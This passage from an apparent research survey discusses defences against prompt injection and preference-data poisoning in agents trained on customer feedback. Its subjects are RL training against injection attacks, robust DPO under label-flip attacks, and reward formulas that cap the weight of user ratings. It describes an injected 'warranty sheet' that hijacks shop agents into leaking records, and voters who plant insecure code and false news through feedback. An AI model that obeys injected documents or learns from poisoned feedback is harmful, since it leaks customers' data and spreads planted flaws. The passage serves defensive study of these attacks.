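If variety matters, relabelled customer traces may be poor training material by themselves. Two hundred sessions with the same warranty sheet all contain the same attack, and a model that learned to resist it might still obey a sheet with a different argument. The provider could use the sheet as a starting point to generate attacks that work in other ways.

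He and colleagues also tried to stop hardened models from giving up on tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed only 15.5% of clean tasks, down from 40.2%. Their full method adds a reward for each token, which compares the token's probability after a note to ignore the injection with its probability after a note to obey it. OpenClaw-RL's hints work similarly, but a hostile document could influence those hints, whereas the developer writes both notes in this method.

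The table follows Qwen3-4B as the researchers added each part, using PIPETTE's attacks for training and an unfamiliar attack for the test.

| Training | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Reward for completing the user's task and not the attacker's | 3.6% | 59.8% |
| With a check of each step against the user's request | 2.4% | 60.8% |
| With token rewards as well | 1.4% | 64.9% |

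The simple reward provided most of the protection against this fixed attack, and the additions mainly helped the model finish its tasks. Attackers that could keep rewriting their attacks did better, succeeding against the full method in up to 10% of tasks across three models, with about 250 attempts per task. That figure is not comparable to SecPO's 8.8%, because SecPO faced a stronger attacking model and more attempts.

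The two studies show that this kind of training can make an ordinary model much harder to hijack. Neither study started with a model that had already learned from hijacked traces, so it is still untested whether the training can repair a poisoned model.

### Training that tolerates some false labels

A provider that keeps using customers' preferences can try to limit the damage from false ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected responses in at most K pairs. In its setting, the provider knows K, or an upper limit on it, but not which pairs are false.

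The method gives each pair a score for how far a swap would shift the training update. In the simplified models that the proofs cover, the score depends only on how different the two responses are, so the provider can calculate it without knowing which label is true. It then removes the K pairs with the highest scores. If N is the total number of pairs and δ is the highest score left, the attacker can shift the average update by at most

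K × δ / (N − K)

If 100 of 10,000 pairs may be false, and trimming lowers the highest scores from about 1.8 to 1.2, the limit falls from about 0.018 to 0.012. Trimming weakens the attack but does not eliminate it, and the provider also loses honest pairs.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 160,000 pairs and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

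| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because only 42% of the false labels were among the removed pairs. Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from the penalty. The method in the last row, which is designed for honest, random mistakes, was the best of the five against random flips but by far the worst against a deliberate attack.

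If K, the assumed number of false labels, is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the provider discards honest data. In smaller experiments on three datasets, the versions with a penalty did worse than ordinary DPO when only 5% of the labels were false. A hostile tenant would probably control far less than 5% of a large service's feedback, so the defence could do more harm than good.

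It also doesn't fit the kettle case well. The shopper's thumbs up is sincere, and she would give a clean session the same rating, so her feedback can't be used to tell the two apart. Her label is false only if "preferred" means "preferred by someone who knew about the leak".

### The case for untrusted feedback

The main objection to taking labels only from trusted sources is that users' feedback is valuable because it comes from people outside the provider's control. Cursor trains on live sessions because it finds the person directing the agent hard to simulate. A payment record can show that a refund was made but not whether the shopper understood the explanation. A provider that accepted only labels it could verify would mostly improve its model at things it already knew how to measure.

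One reply is to use the feedback but limit what it can decide. Let F be the user's rating, from −1 to +1, and w a small weight:

reward = (1 − S) × (C + w × F)

With w at 0.2, a clean refund with a thumbs up gets a reward of 1.2. The kettle session gets 0 however much the shopper liked it, because S is 0 and multiplies everything else. The shopper is the best judge of whether the reply helped her, so her rating can add to the reward, but it can't override S because she has no authority to decide where the shop's records may go.

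A small weight will not stop every attack. The insecure code that voters planted in *LLM Hypnosis* could be part of the requested work, so a list of permitted actions would not catch it. In the same study, diluting the hostile votes did not stop the false-news attack, but the researchers did not test giving each vote less weight.

A provider can also hold feedback for, say, a month before training on it. In that time, a customer may report a leak or a tool's maker may disclose a break-in, and the provider can discard the affected sessions. The delay helps only if someone notices the harm, and it gives up most of the benefit of a fast training loop like Cursor's.

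Finally, the provider can require confirmation from independent tenants before it rewards an unfamiliar behaviour. Counting accounts is not enough, for the same reasons that caps per tenant can fail, but the provider can use the source records from the previous section to check whether the confirmations are independent. If customers of five shops praise sessions that contain the same unusual step, but all five agents had read the same warranty sheet, the provider should count one source, not five. Requiring confirmation would delay or exclude useful methods that only one tenant has discovered, unless the provider's own staff check them.
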